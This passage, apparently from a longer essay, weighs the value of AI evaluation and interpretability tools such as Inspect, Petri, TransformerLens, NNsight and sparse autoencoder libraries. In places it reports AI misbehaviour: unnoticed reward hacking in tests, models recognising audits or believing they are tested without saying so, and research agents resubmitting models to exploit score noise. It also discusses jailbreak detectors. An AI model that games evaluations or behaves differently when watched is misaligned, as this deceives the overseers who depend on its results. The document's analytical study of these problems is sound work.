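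Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs at the same time. A neutral owner makes sense for a tool that compares Anthropic's models with its competitors', but Petri and Inspect now depend on the same nonprofit, which Allaire founded.

### What users would have used instead

Apollo and METR already had working frameworks, so their gain from Inspect is only its improvement over those frameworks. Still, their decisions are much stronger evidence than downloads, because downloading takes almost no effort. Apollo expected to spend weeks moving its tests and gave up some control, so it must have thought the gain outweighed both.

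The time saved at a few large organisations may not be enough to justify a framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five organisations each avoid six person-months of building, spend one person-month migrating, and avoid half a person-year of upkeep annually for two years. Together they save about 7 person-years. If three people worked on the framework for two and a half years, it took 7.5 person-years. The work saved at these five organisations would roughly equal the work put into the framework, so high leverage would have to come from smaller users or from benefits other than saved time.

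For many smaller users, the alternative to Inspect Evals is the code published with a benchmark's paper, which often nobody maintains. The best testimony that this matters comes from Sid Black, a researcher at UK AISI, in Arcadia Impact's appeal for funds. Black said Inspect Evals let the team test models on a much wider range of evaluations than would otherwise have been possible, and so make stronger and more general claims. If so, the collection enabled additional research rather than only speeding up existing work. But Arcadia Impact asked users for testimonials to support its appeal, and those who found the collection useless had little reason to write one.

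Apollo also chose Inspect partly because it expected others to do the same. It described Inspect as the obvious choice for the community to settle on, and expected the benefits to grow as more developers joined. Another framework could perhaps have become the common standard, in which case Inspect's developers deserve credit only for establishing a standard sooner or making it better. They probably did some of both. Apollo's account of how its doubts faded is largely about how quickly and well Inspect's developers responded, and if the team had been worse, Apollo and perhaps METR might have kept their own software.

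### What a common standard adds

A common framework also makes results easier to compare. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors to Inspect Evals check a new version of a published test. They run leading models on part of it and look for scores within 5% of the original. Larger differences are fairly common because a test's creators often don't publish settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Two laboratories that each write their own version of a test may therefore get different scores for the same model and not know why.

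Detailed logs also make statistical comparisons more precise. Suppose that model A answers 80% of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 76%. With only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 2.9 percentage points,

so the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points, and B might be just as good. With both models' answers to every question, a researcher can instead calculate the difference on each question and use

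SE = SD of the differences ÷ √400.

If A alone is right on 7% of the questions and B alone on 3%, this standard error is about 1.6 points and the interval is 0.9 to 7.1, so A is now clearly ahead. These numbers are invented. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The method requires each model's individual results on the same questions. A shared test that logs every answer provides these, even when different groups ran the two models.

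Older tests can also become useful again. In *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a programmer moved a roughly three-year-old benchmark of ethical behaviour to the framework and ran recent Claude models on it. The programmer hoped the benchmark could give early warning if a new model behaved much less ethically than its predecessors.

Some of these benefits don't require everyone to use the same framework. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format that records each score with the context needed to interpret it, along with software that converts existing results into that format. Tidyverse's evaluation package for the statistical language R reuses Inspect's log viewer, even though Inspect is written for Python. If a common format provides most of the comparability, one more framework does less harm than it seems to, and the argument for a single framework depends more on saving effort.

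### Shared bugs and blind spots

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, and that errors in it could spread through the research community. Both Inspect and Inspect Evals have had such errors. According to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes, version 0.3.23 of Inspect fixed a standard scorer that failed to recognize numbers containing a period. Before the fix, the scorer could have marked correct decimal answers wrong.

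In 2025, users of Inspect Evals told Arcadia Impact about tests that crashed and, worse, tests that failed silently. In some of the silent failures, the model's tools were set up wrongly or the model was reward hacking unnoticed. Updates to other software could also change how a test behaved without warning. Some users therefore ran their own quality checks before trusting a test, repeating work the shared collection was supposed to save. An estimate of the collection's value based on the number of users would not account for this repeated work.

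Inspect Evals' own checks can miss errors. To save money, contributors often test a new version on only 10–20% of the questions or spend no more than $100, so they can miss rare errors. Comparing the new version's scores with the original's also can't reveal mistakes copied from the original, and Abbas and colleagues list buggy original code among their main difficulties.

After an error in a test is corrected, new scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. In February 2026 the maintainers raised its time limit to six minutes, which could improve a model's score without any change in the model. In the guide's illustrative figures, a newer model leads an older one by 4.6 points when the two run on different versions of the test, but by 3.5 points when both run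 on the new version. Each test now has a version number that changes whenever its scores might stop being comparable.

Private tests have errors too. METR's 2026 update changed or removed some of its own tasks because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Its estimates moved somewhat, but the corrections may not have been the main reason, because the same update also added many long tasks and changed frameworks. *Every Benchmark Is Broken* describes an audit that found errors in the widely used Terminal-Bench. It recommends having AI systems search benchmarks for mistakes and names Lunette, which works with Inspect, as one system that can do this.

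Sharing code therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more errors. More people can find a bug, and one correction reaches everyone who updates. By November 2026 Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining Inspect Evals. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) asks users who find a problem to upload logs that show it, which is practical because all the logs have the same format.

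The greater danger is that organisations using the same framework also share its errors. If two institutes get the same alarming result with separate code, a bug is an unlikely explanation, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they used the same scorer. For tests that could affect whether a company releases a model, a second implementation may be worth building even though it looks like wasted effort.

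Default settings can spread a weakness in the same way. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses another grader. Anthropic found signs of a related bias in Petri's pilot, where GPT-5 as a judge rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing different graders, but newcomers to evaluation, whom a shared framework helps most, are also the most likely to keep the defaults.

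Blind spots are harder to correct than bugs. Users can report a wrong score, but they are unlikely to notice behaviour that the shared tests don't cover. Anthropic presents Petri's scenario descriptions as examples and encourages researchers to write their own, which would help. Petri's auditor writes in a recognizable style. When Anthropic compared the first version's simulated user messages with real ones, the word "curious" was 233 times as common in the simulated ones. A model that learned to associate this style with testing could behave well in every audit that used the same auditor, and the organisations running those audits might all reach the same false conclusion.

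## What interpretability libraries made possible

Safety researchers also want to see what happens inside a model, partly because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022, made this much easier for people outside the large companies. It is hard to say how much of their research would have happened without it.

### One experiment in TransformerLens

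*Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda's introduction to the TransformerLens library, includes a short experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads a sentence about John and Mary going to the store that ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the sensible next word is "John". The aim is to find where in the model the information behind that choice is located.

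The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researcher subtracts the score of "Mary" from the score of "John". A difference of *d* makes "John" *e*^*d* times as likely as "Mary". Here the difference is 4.276, so "John" is about 72 times as likely. If John gives the milk instead, the difference is −2.738, and "Mary" is about 15 times as likely.

GPT-2 Small processes text in 12 layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word, and these numbers are its activations. The experiment then goes as follows:

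1. Run the model on the first sentence with the command `run_with_cache`, which returns the scores along with a copy of the activations.
2. Start the model on the second sentence, with a hook at one layer and one word. A hook is a small function that runs when the model reaches that point. This one discards the activation the model has just computed and puts in the saved one from the first sentence.
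3. Let the model finish, and calculate the difference between "John" and "Mary" again.
4. Repeat for every layer and every word, which takes about 200 runs.

The result of each run is the share of the original behaviour that the replacement restored:

recovery = (difference after replacement + 2.738) ÷ (4.276 + 2.738)

A replacement that raises the difference to 0.77 has therefore restored half of it. In the early layers, only replacements at the second mention of the name have an effect, as expected, since that is the only word that differs. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last word, where the model uses it to choose a name.

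Researchers call this activation patching. It is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher changed one thing inside the model and watched the answer change. The same hooks can delete a component. When Nanda set the output of one small part of the first layer to zero, the model's prediction error on a test sentence rose from 3.999 to 5.453.

### What a researcher would otherwise write

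PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, already has hooks, so none of this strictly requires a special library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a rival library, NNsight, and presents the same experiment with and without it. Forcing three neurons in a model to a high value flipped its output from "truth" to "lie". The intervention took six lines in plain PyTorch and three in NNsight.

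TransformerLens helps more by reducing what a researcher has to know and remember than by saving three lines of code. PyTorch's hooks attach to whole layers, which makes the values computed within a layer awkward to reach, and a hook left in place by mistake keeps altering every later run. TransformerLens names each activation and removes temporary hooks after the run, although a crash partway through can still leave one behind.

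Models also differ in how they label their parts. For example, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, while Llama's are under `model.layers` (Dumas, 2025). TransformerLens originally rewrote every model in one standard form so that the same experiment worked on all of them. But somebody had to adapt each new kind of model by hand, and the rewritten version could give slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight works on the original models, so the numbers are exact but the labels still vary. Dumas wrote *nnterp*, a thin layer on top of NNsight, to standardize the labels and keep the numbers exact.

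Shared libraries can also prevent errors. An update to Hugging Face's widely used model software changed how Llama and Qwen layers return their activations, and Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's automatic checks caught the change on the first day. Such bugs are dangerous because a model given the wrong activation still produces an answer, which the researcher may mistake for a finding.

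### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Anthropic had already solved many of these problems for its own staff. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described an internal tool for studying models too large for one computer. A server loaded the model, and researchers used an ordinary notebook to attach "probes" to named points inside it. The tool was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on other Anthropic software.

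Anthropic's researchers came to use Garcon for "essentially all" of their interpretability work, even on models small enough not to need it. They liked having the same interface everywhere and a model already running on a server, which cut the "time to first plot", the wait between having an idea and seeing a first chart. Anthropic published a description of Garcon but did not release the code, which depended on the company's own systems.

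Nanda co-authored Garcon. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalls leaving Anthropic, trying independent research and becoming extremely frustrated with the open-source tools. There was excellent software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. TransformerLens took its main ideas from Garcon, including the named points.

This history made the project less risky than most new tools, because Nanda had seen a similar tool succeed with a whole research team and knew which features people used. The history also suggests that the library was replaceable to some extent, since a good programmer might need only weeks to write a basic version. Another open library for reading and editing activations, baukit, dates from the same year, and pyvene and NNsight followed by 2024.

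Writing a substitute is even easier today. According to its PyPI page, *IRTK* is a library with more than 170 analysis modules, and Anthropic's Opus model generated the first version. Its developer warns that results may vary. IRTK was also inspired by TransformerLens, so it is poor evidence of what people would have had in 2022 without TransformerLens. In the earlier table, TransformerLens probably started near the top row, where users have almost nothing else, and has since moved towards the bottom, where they have a good alternative.

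### What the library contributed to particular studies

The README's gallery lists eight papers and posts as research involving TransformerLens. It leaves out projects that failed, and Nanda co-wrote five of the eight. The gallery is therefore better evidence that the library suited its creator's research than that it helped other researchers.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny model trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model was trained on 30% of the possible pairs, soon memorized them, and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed and apparently sudden improvement grokking.

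Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the model had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Each candidate answer *c* then gets a score made up of terms of the form

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which are largest when *c* is the right remainder. The model uses five values of *w*, called frequencies. When the researchers deleted those five from the model's output, its performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly.

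Because they knew the method, they could look for it during training. It built up gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the scores on new pairs improved. Anyone who knew what to measure could have seen this seemingly sudden ability developing. They could not predict when the jump would come, but the finding is still encouraging for safety researchers who worry about dangerous abilities appearing without warning.

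The paper illustrates well what people can learn by reading and editing activations, but it is weak evidence of TransformerLens's value. Its acknowledgments thank the makers of five other software packages, including PyTorch and the plotting library Plotly, but don't mention TransformerLens, so the result probably didn't depend on it.

The link is closer in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which cites the library and automates the kind of experiment described above. The paper's program, ACDC, treats a model as a network of connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a second prompt that lacks the behaviour under study. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections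 form the "circuit" that produces the behaviour.

ACDC was tested on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 of 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Automating this step saves time because checking thousands of connections manually is slow, but people still had to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what each part of the circuit does.

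ACDC tended to miss components that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the threshold and the measure of success. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, a 2024 follow-up, found that ACDC often took hours per circuit and was no more accurate than other methods. Even so, it gave other researchers a method to improve on, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it as its example of automated circuit discovery.

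*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of how language models rely on shortcuts in physics problems, used TransformerLens for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and plain hooks for one with 32 billion. Before the main experiments, the researchers checked that they could patch activations in the two smaller models. On the largest, they checked only its output probabilities and whether repeated runs agreed. They were able to work without the library, but they attempted less on the model that they studied that way.

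### A way into the field

TransformerLens may have mattered most to beginners. Callum McDougall used it to write the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a course that prepares people for technical AI safety work. Students build GPT-2 from scratch and then use the library to find "induction heads", parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. A simple test is to give GPT-2 the same string of 50 random words twice. Its predictions are terrible the first time through and very good the second. Later, students reproduce the published analysis behind the John and Mary experiment.

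The tutorials come with solutions and code to copy, so a student can repeat real research before having an original idea. Joseph Bloom's career shows how this access can help. The README's examples from users include one of his early projects, which used TransformerLens to examine models that choose actions. He went on to write SAE Lens and later recruited Bryce Meyer, a professional software engineer, to maintain TransformerLens.

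One user's success is weak evidence about other users. The mouse study found that easier access mainly brought in new researchers, but it could compare the same mice before and after the rules changed. A similar study here would need to follow ARENA's students and comparable people who never took the course. Even then, much of any difference between the groups would be due to the teaching. McDougall also wrote an NNsight tutorial for ARENA, so the course could probably have used a different library if TransformerLens had not existed.

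### Access to large models

TransformerLens normally runs on the researcher's own machine, which limits it to models that fit there. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialized processors, far more than most university groups have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service based at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded and shares them among researchers.

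Researchers write an experiment in NNsight much as they would in PyTorch. NNsight records the operations without running them, and one extra setting sends the record to NDIF. The server performs the operations while its copy of the model runs, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Many people can safely share one copy because they send descriptions of experiments rather than arbitrary code. Anthropic's researchers could share a Garcon server too, but Garcon ran whatever code they sent, which would be risky on a service open to outsiders.

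For models that fit on a local machine, NNsight and TransformerLens are close substitutes. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, patching an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about a third of a second with either, though TransformerLens needed 21 seconds to load the model while NNsight needed 6. NDIF supplies computing power, which a library alone cannot. In mid-2026 it offered free research access to Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. It doesn't cover closed models such as Claude, whose owners would have to take part.

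NDIF costs much more than writing a library. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, or about $82,000 per paper. This figure is rough because the grant also pays for training and future use, and some of the papers may have used NNsight without NDIF.

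In April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers on its research page but claimed more than 1,000 research citations on another page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The two counts probably measure different things, since a paper can cite NNsight without using it. NDIF also relies partly on users to report their publications.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports a European trial that gave 16 interpretability researchers access to a similar service for about six weeks. About half of those who answered estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. Savings of 10–50% correspond to working 1.1 to 2 times as fast. But few participants gave feedback, and the proportions would fit just six people. METR's trials also showed that users can badly misjudge their own speed. Users complained that downloading activations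 sometimes took 30 minutes and that the server occasionally froze.

### Sharing trained components

SAE Lens and Neuronpedia let researchers share trained sparse autoencoders as well as code. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that people can recognize what each feature stands for. Training one takes computing power and a good deal of trial and error. SAE Lens, which Bloom built on top of TransformerLens, provides code for training these networks and loading ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia is a website that shows the features alongside text that activates them, so people can explore a model without writing code.

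Established groups have found this useful too. When Anthropic released an open-source library, written by two members of its fellowship programme, for tracing the steps behind a model's answer, it shared example graphs on Neuronpedia and invited outsiders to look for interesting circuits. Anthropic had the staff to build its own website, so its choice to use Neuronpedia is better evidence of the site's usefulness than a count of visitors. However, interest in sparse autoencoders has since fallen, and the usefulness of a shared collection depends on the method that produced it.

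### Did cheap tools steer research toward small models?

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied models far weaker than the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers and recorded the largest open model in each. In 60.6% of those published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much more capable open models already existed. The same team built NDIF to close this gap, and the survey is now more than two years old, but the basic pattern is plausible.

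TransformerLens may have contributed. Its demonstrations and central parts of the ARENA tutorials use GPT-2 Small, so a student's first research idea is likely to be about GPT-2 too. The library was also slow to support new models. Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* lists missing models among users' most common complaints, so some people wanted to study other models and couldn't easily do so. Version 3.0 supports more than 9,000 models.

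But easier access doesn't necessarily change what people study. The European service offered a 70-billion-parameter model, but its users worked mainly with GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. Some wanted larger models, and others wanted more small, modern ones. Small models are quicker to run and easier to understand completely, and researchers can check their work against earlier results on them. Researchers would probably have favoured small models even without TransformerLens, though not quite as strongly.

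This matters for safety because a finding about one small model may not hold for a large one, or even for another small one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers who changed the training settings got models that solved the same addition problem differently. Yet *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still calls the task a canonical problem. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that their measures were specific to small networks on one task. If a library mostly leads to more studies of this kind, the time it saves is less valuable than it seems.

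Nanda replies in the README that people can solve many important problems with a small model in a free online notebook. The two papers above support this. When the papers came out, Nanda and Conmy were both independent researchers, and most of their co-authors worked at universities or nonprofits. For many people in that position, the realistic alternative was to do no interpretability research. Methods also carry over to larger models better than individual findings do. Researchers now use the patching technique from the GPT-2 demonstration on models with billions of parameters.

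The reply is much weaker for researchers who already had access to large models, since an easy tool could have drawn them away from more relevant experiments. It has also become weaker for newcomers, because NDIF now offers large models for free. A student with a laptop can start on GPT-2 and then check whether the result holds in a model hundreds of times larger.

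## How long tools last and what upkeep costs

In the break-even example, the tool is used for three years and needs half a person-year of upkeep annually. TransformerLens has lasted longer than three years, but only because its maintainers rebuilt it. METR replaced its platform, Vivaria, after about three years. Tools lose their value when models change, when a better tool appears, or when researchers abandon the method a tool supports. Coding agents are a newer threat because they can write a substitute on demand.

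### Keeping up with new models

Until 2026, researchers could use a new architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that a family of models shares) in TransformerLens only after someone had rewritten it in the tool's own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this approach a beautiful design in theory, but in practice support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for missing ones kept accumulating.

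The problem was already clear in April 2024, when Meyer became the main maintainer. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and those who did had trouble making sure the copy gave the same outputs as the original. Testing was awkward because even the smallest Llama model had 7 billion parameters. Meyer listed several possible solutions, including a general wrapper around the original models, and thought it very likely that none would be the final answer. The maintainers released the wrapper two years later.

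Version 3.0 runs the original model from Hugging Face. A short adapter for each architecture records which parts of the model do what and attaches hooks with standard names to those parts. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, or about 190 models per adapter. Not all 9,000 have been fully tested, and the maintainers publish a list of those that have.

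Suppose, for illustration, that users care about 20 new architectures a year. If copying each one takes a week and writing an adapter takes a day, adapters would reduce the work from 20 weeks a year to four. A rewrite that takes one person a full year would then need about three years to save maintainers as much time as it took. The better argument for the rewrite is that researchers would spend less time waiting for their model to be supported, or studying an older one instead.

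Upgrading also takes users time. The old version adjusted a model's weights on loading to make its activations easier to interpret. The new one doesn't by default, so a script that switches to the new loader produces different values unless its owner turns the old processing back on. At release, the new loader also lacked the old option for spreading a model over several processors. Old code still runs through a compatibility layer, but Larson warns that this layer takes effort to maintain and may disappear in version 4. Repeating an experiment from 2023 may require the 2023 version of the library.

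### What the upkeep of TransformerLens cost

Meyer started part time and hoped to work on the library full time for at least a year. In the first month, Meyer merged about 30 contributions from around 20 people, many of which had gone unanswered for a long time. According to a later Manifund update, posted while version 3.0 was still in beta, full-time development was funded until the end of that year. The beta already handled 90% of what people did with version 2 and could in principle load almost 5,000 models, up from 200. The developers held back the official release until it could handle the remaining 10%.

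If the job was between half time and full time from April 2024 to April 2026, it took one to two person-years, not counting volunteers. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that is $100,000 to $200,000, or at most $400 for each of the 500 or more public repositories that rely on the library. The lower end matches the upkeep in the break-even example. At the upper end, the tool in that example would need about 12 users to break even instead of 8. Full-time upkeep is therefore affordable for a popular library, but it could use up the entire benefit of a tool with a dozen users.

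Finding the right maintainer may be harder than finding the money. Meyer, whom Joseph Bloom had recruited, introduced Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer on other projects. Larson began contributing in autumn 2025 and had a few months to learn the code before becoming the main maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer kept helping until the release. Both handovers depended on somebody knowing a capable engineer who happened to be interested. A government institute and a nonprofit support Inspect, so it should be less vulnerable to one person leaving.

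### Vivaria and its replacement

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect shows what can survive when an organisation drops a working tool. METR wrote its *Comparison with Inspect* in August 2024, well before the switch was complete, so the comparison reflects the views of people who still had reasons to prefer their own tool.

Vivaria was a web application on a central server, where METR's staff could all look at the same runs. It was especially good for working on an agent by hand. The agent could propose several next actions, and a researcher could ask for more, rate them, or block one before it ran. The researcher could also return to an earlier point in a run, change the agent's settings and continue from there. Vivaria also had commands to set up a task without an agent, so METR could check the task or pay a human expert to attempt it.

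Inspect had none of these features built in at the time, although its developers were about to add human approval of actions. But it could run simple question-and-answer tests, which Vivaria handled only through a workaround, and it saved logs in a standard format that anyone could open without an account on METR's server. Sharing logs may well matter more than rewinding agents to an organisation that works with governments and other evaluators.

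According to METR's *Vivaria*, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and is winding down new features for Vivaria, its old platform. It is moving both its evaluations and its agent development to Inspect, so it presumably decided that it could rebuild Vivaria's hands-on features or do without them. In 2024, METR considered turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect. It later wrote Hawk for that job, bringing back some of Vivaria's design. METR therefore built some of this infrastructure twice, though it didn't have to write the underlying framework the second time.

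The tasks survived better than the software. METR had defined them in a separate format, the METR Task Standard, and UK AISI had an internal library that let Inspect use environments written in that format. METR gave the standard proper version numbers so that people could rely on it, but warned that Vivaria's own interfaces could change at any time. This was sensible, because a task that takes an expert a day to solve, and several paid attempts to show how hard it is, costs far more to replace than a page for viewing transcripts.

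### The decline of sparse autoencoders

Upkeep can't save a tool if researchers lose interest in the method it serves. SAE Lens helps people train networks called sparse autoencoders. Researchers turned to these networks because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and they hoped the autoencoders' features would be easier to recognize.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. These users may disguise a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, because a useful detector has to work on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

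The simplest detector was a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The alternative used the same kind of sum, but over a few sparse autoencoder features instead of all the raw activations. With fewer inputs, it should have been less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples, and so better at handling new jailbreaks.

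Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, which was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector with a single feature couldn't fit its own training examples, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

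This comparison covered only one task, and it slightly favoured the probe because the team had already used sparse autoencoders to find and remove accidental clues the probe could have exploited, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of data cleaning with simpler methods. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

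*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raised a more basic doubt, using artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction, a standard measure of its quality, and still miss nearly all the features it is supposed to find.

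DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It kept using them for some purposes, such as exploring a model's unexplained failures. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team described a wider move from reverse-engineering whole models towards problems where it could measure progress.

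Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more.

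The team also has newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to recover the activation from the description. Researchers can read these descriptions directly, whereas the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

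Research on sparse autoencoders has shrunk but not stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on them by members of its fellowship programme, who called them a valuable tool. The same month, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) discussed a paper that defends using them to steer a model's behaviour, in reply to an earlier paper in which simple methods outperformed them.

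In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the original reason for using sparse autoencoders, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, Cammarata says a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape. In preliminary checks of one 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that people outside interpretability were ecstatic about the work while specialists thought it was fine. If Cammarata is right, researchers can often study neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

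TransformerLens has lost much less from this than SAE Lens. It reads a model's activations, which are the starting point for work on linear probes, neurons and sparse autoencoders alike. In 2024 Meyer also removed a recently added sparse autoencoder feature from TransformerLens and directed its users to SAE Lens, so TransformerLens didn't have to maintain it. A builder who can't predict which method will win is probably safer working on the step that all the methods share, even if a specialized tool would save its first users more time.

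### Coding agents as competitors and users

Maintaining an old tool matters less when an agent can write a new one in a few hours. METR tracks this ability with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on hard tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

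Twenty-seven hours is three or four working days. A basic version of TransformerLens might take a good programmer weeks, which is still a little beyond this range, but at the current rate the horizon would reach a 160-hour working month in about nine months. Small private tools are already well within range, but it is harder to say whether a researcher could trust them. A 50% success rate is poor for measuring instruments unless their users can tell which ones work, and faulty interpretability code often gives believable numbers.

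Agents are also much better at writing a test's code than at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Well-chosen tests are therefore harder to replace than the framework that runs them.

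Maintainers can use agents too. Larson is building a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter for a new architecture from its Hugging Face name, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job. The task suits an agent well because TransformerLens has checks that compare each adapter's output with the original model's, so a wrong draft should fail before any researcher relies on it. If the plan works, the upkeep that nearly caused the library to fall behind will take little effort.

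Agents may also become the heaviest users of shared tools. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. An agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then read the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on larger models. In nearly all the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the originals.

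The agents produced 1,601 methods. The evaluator used three to five safety benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour and three more to check that the model hadn't become less capable. If most of the methods reached the evaluator, the project ran benchmarks around 10,000 times, which few human teams would do. Improvements from training against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, so the agents needed several good tests of the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to work towards for a new kind of misbehaviour with no benchmark.

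This is good evidence for shared tests and auditing tools but weaker evidence for shared libraries, because the agents seem to have needed someone else's measurements far more than someone else's code. They wrote each training method as a self-contained program, and they could copy code from one another. In a single trial, cutting off their internet access made no detectable difference.

The agents also couldn't safely have written the measurements themselves. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Running a slightly noisy test once, as a person might, gives a slightly noisy answer, but an agent that runs it 150 times and keeps the best result can make noise look like a discovery. Tests for agents therefore need more careful upkeep than tests for people. They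 also need harder questions as models improve, because a benchmark that every model passes is no use for comparing training methods.

Agents also change what a tool's time savings are worth. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to the human researchers whose ideas they compared with the agents'. At that rate, a library that saves an agent an hour saves about $4, plus the cost of any computing time the agent would have wasted. As agents do more of the routine work, a tool's value will depend less on convenience and more on preventing wrong results.

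### Whether a short life is a failure

A tool that dies young can still have been worth building if it repaid its cost first. In the break-even example with *n* users, the time needed to repay the year of building is that year divided by the users' annual gain minus upkeep:

payback time in years = 1 ÷ (0.11*n* − 0.5).

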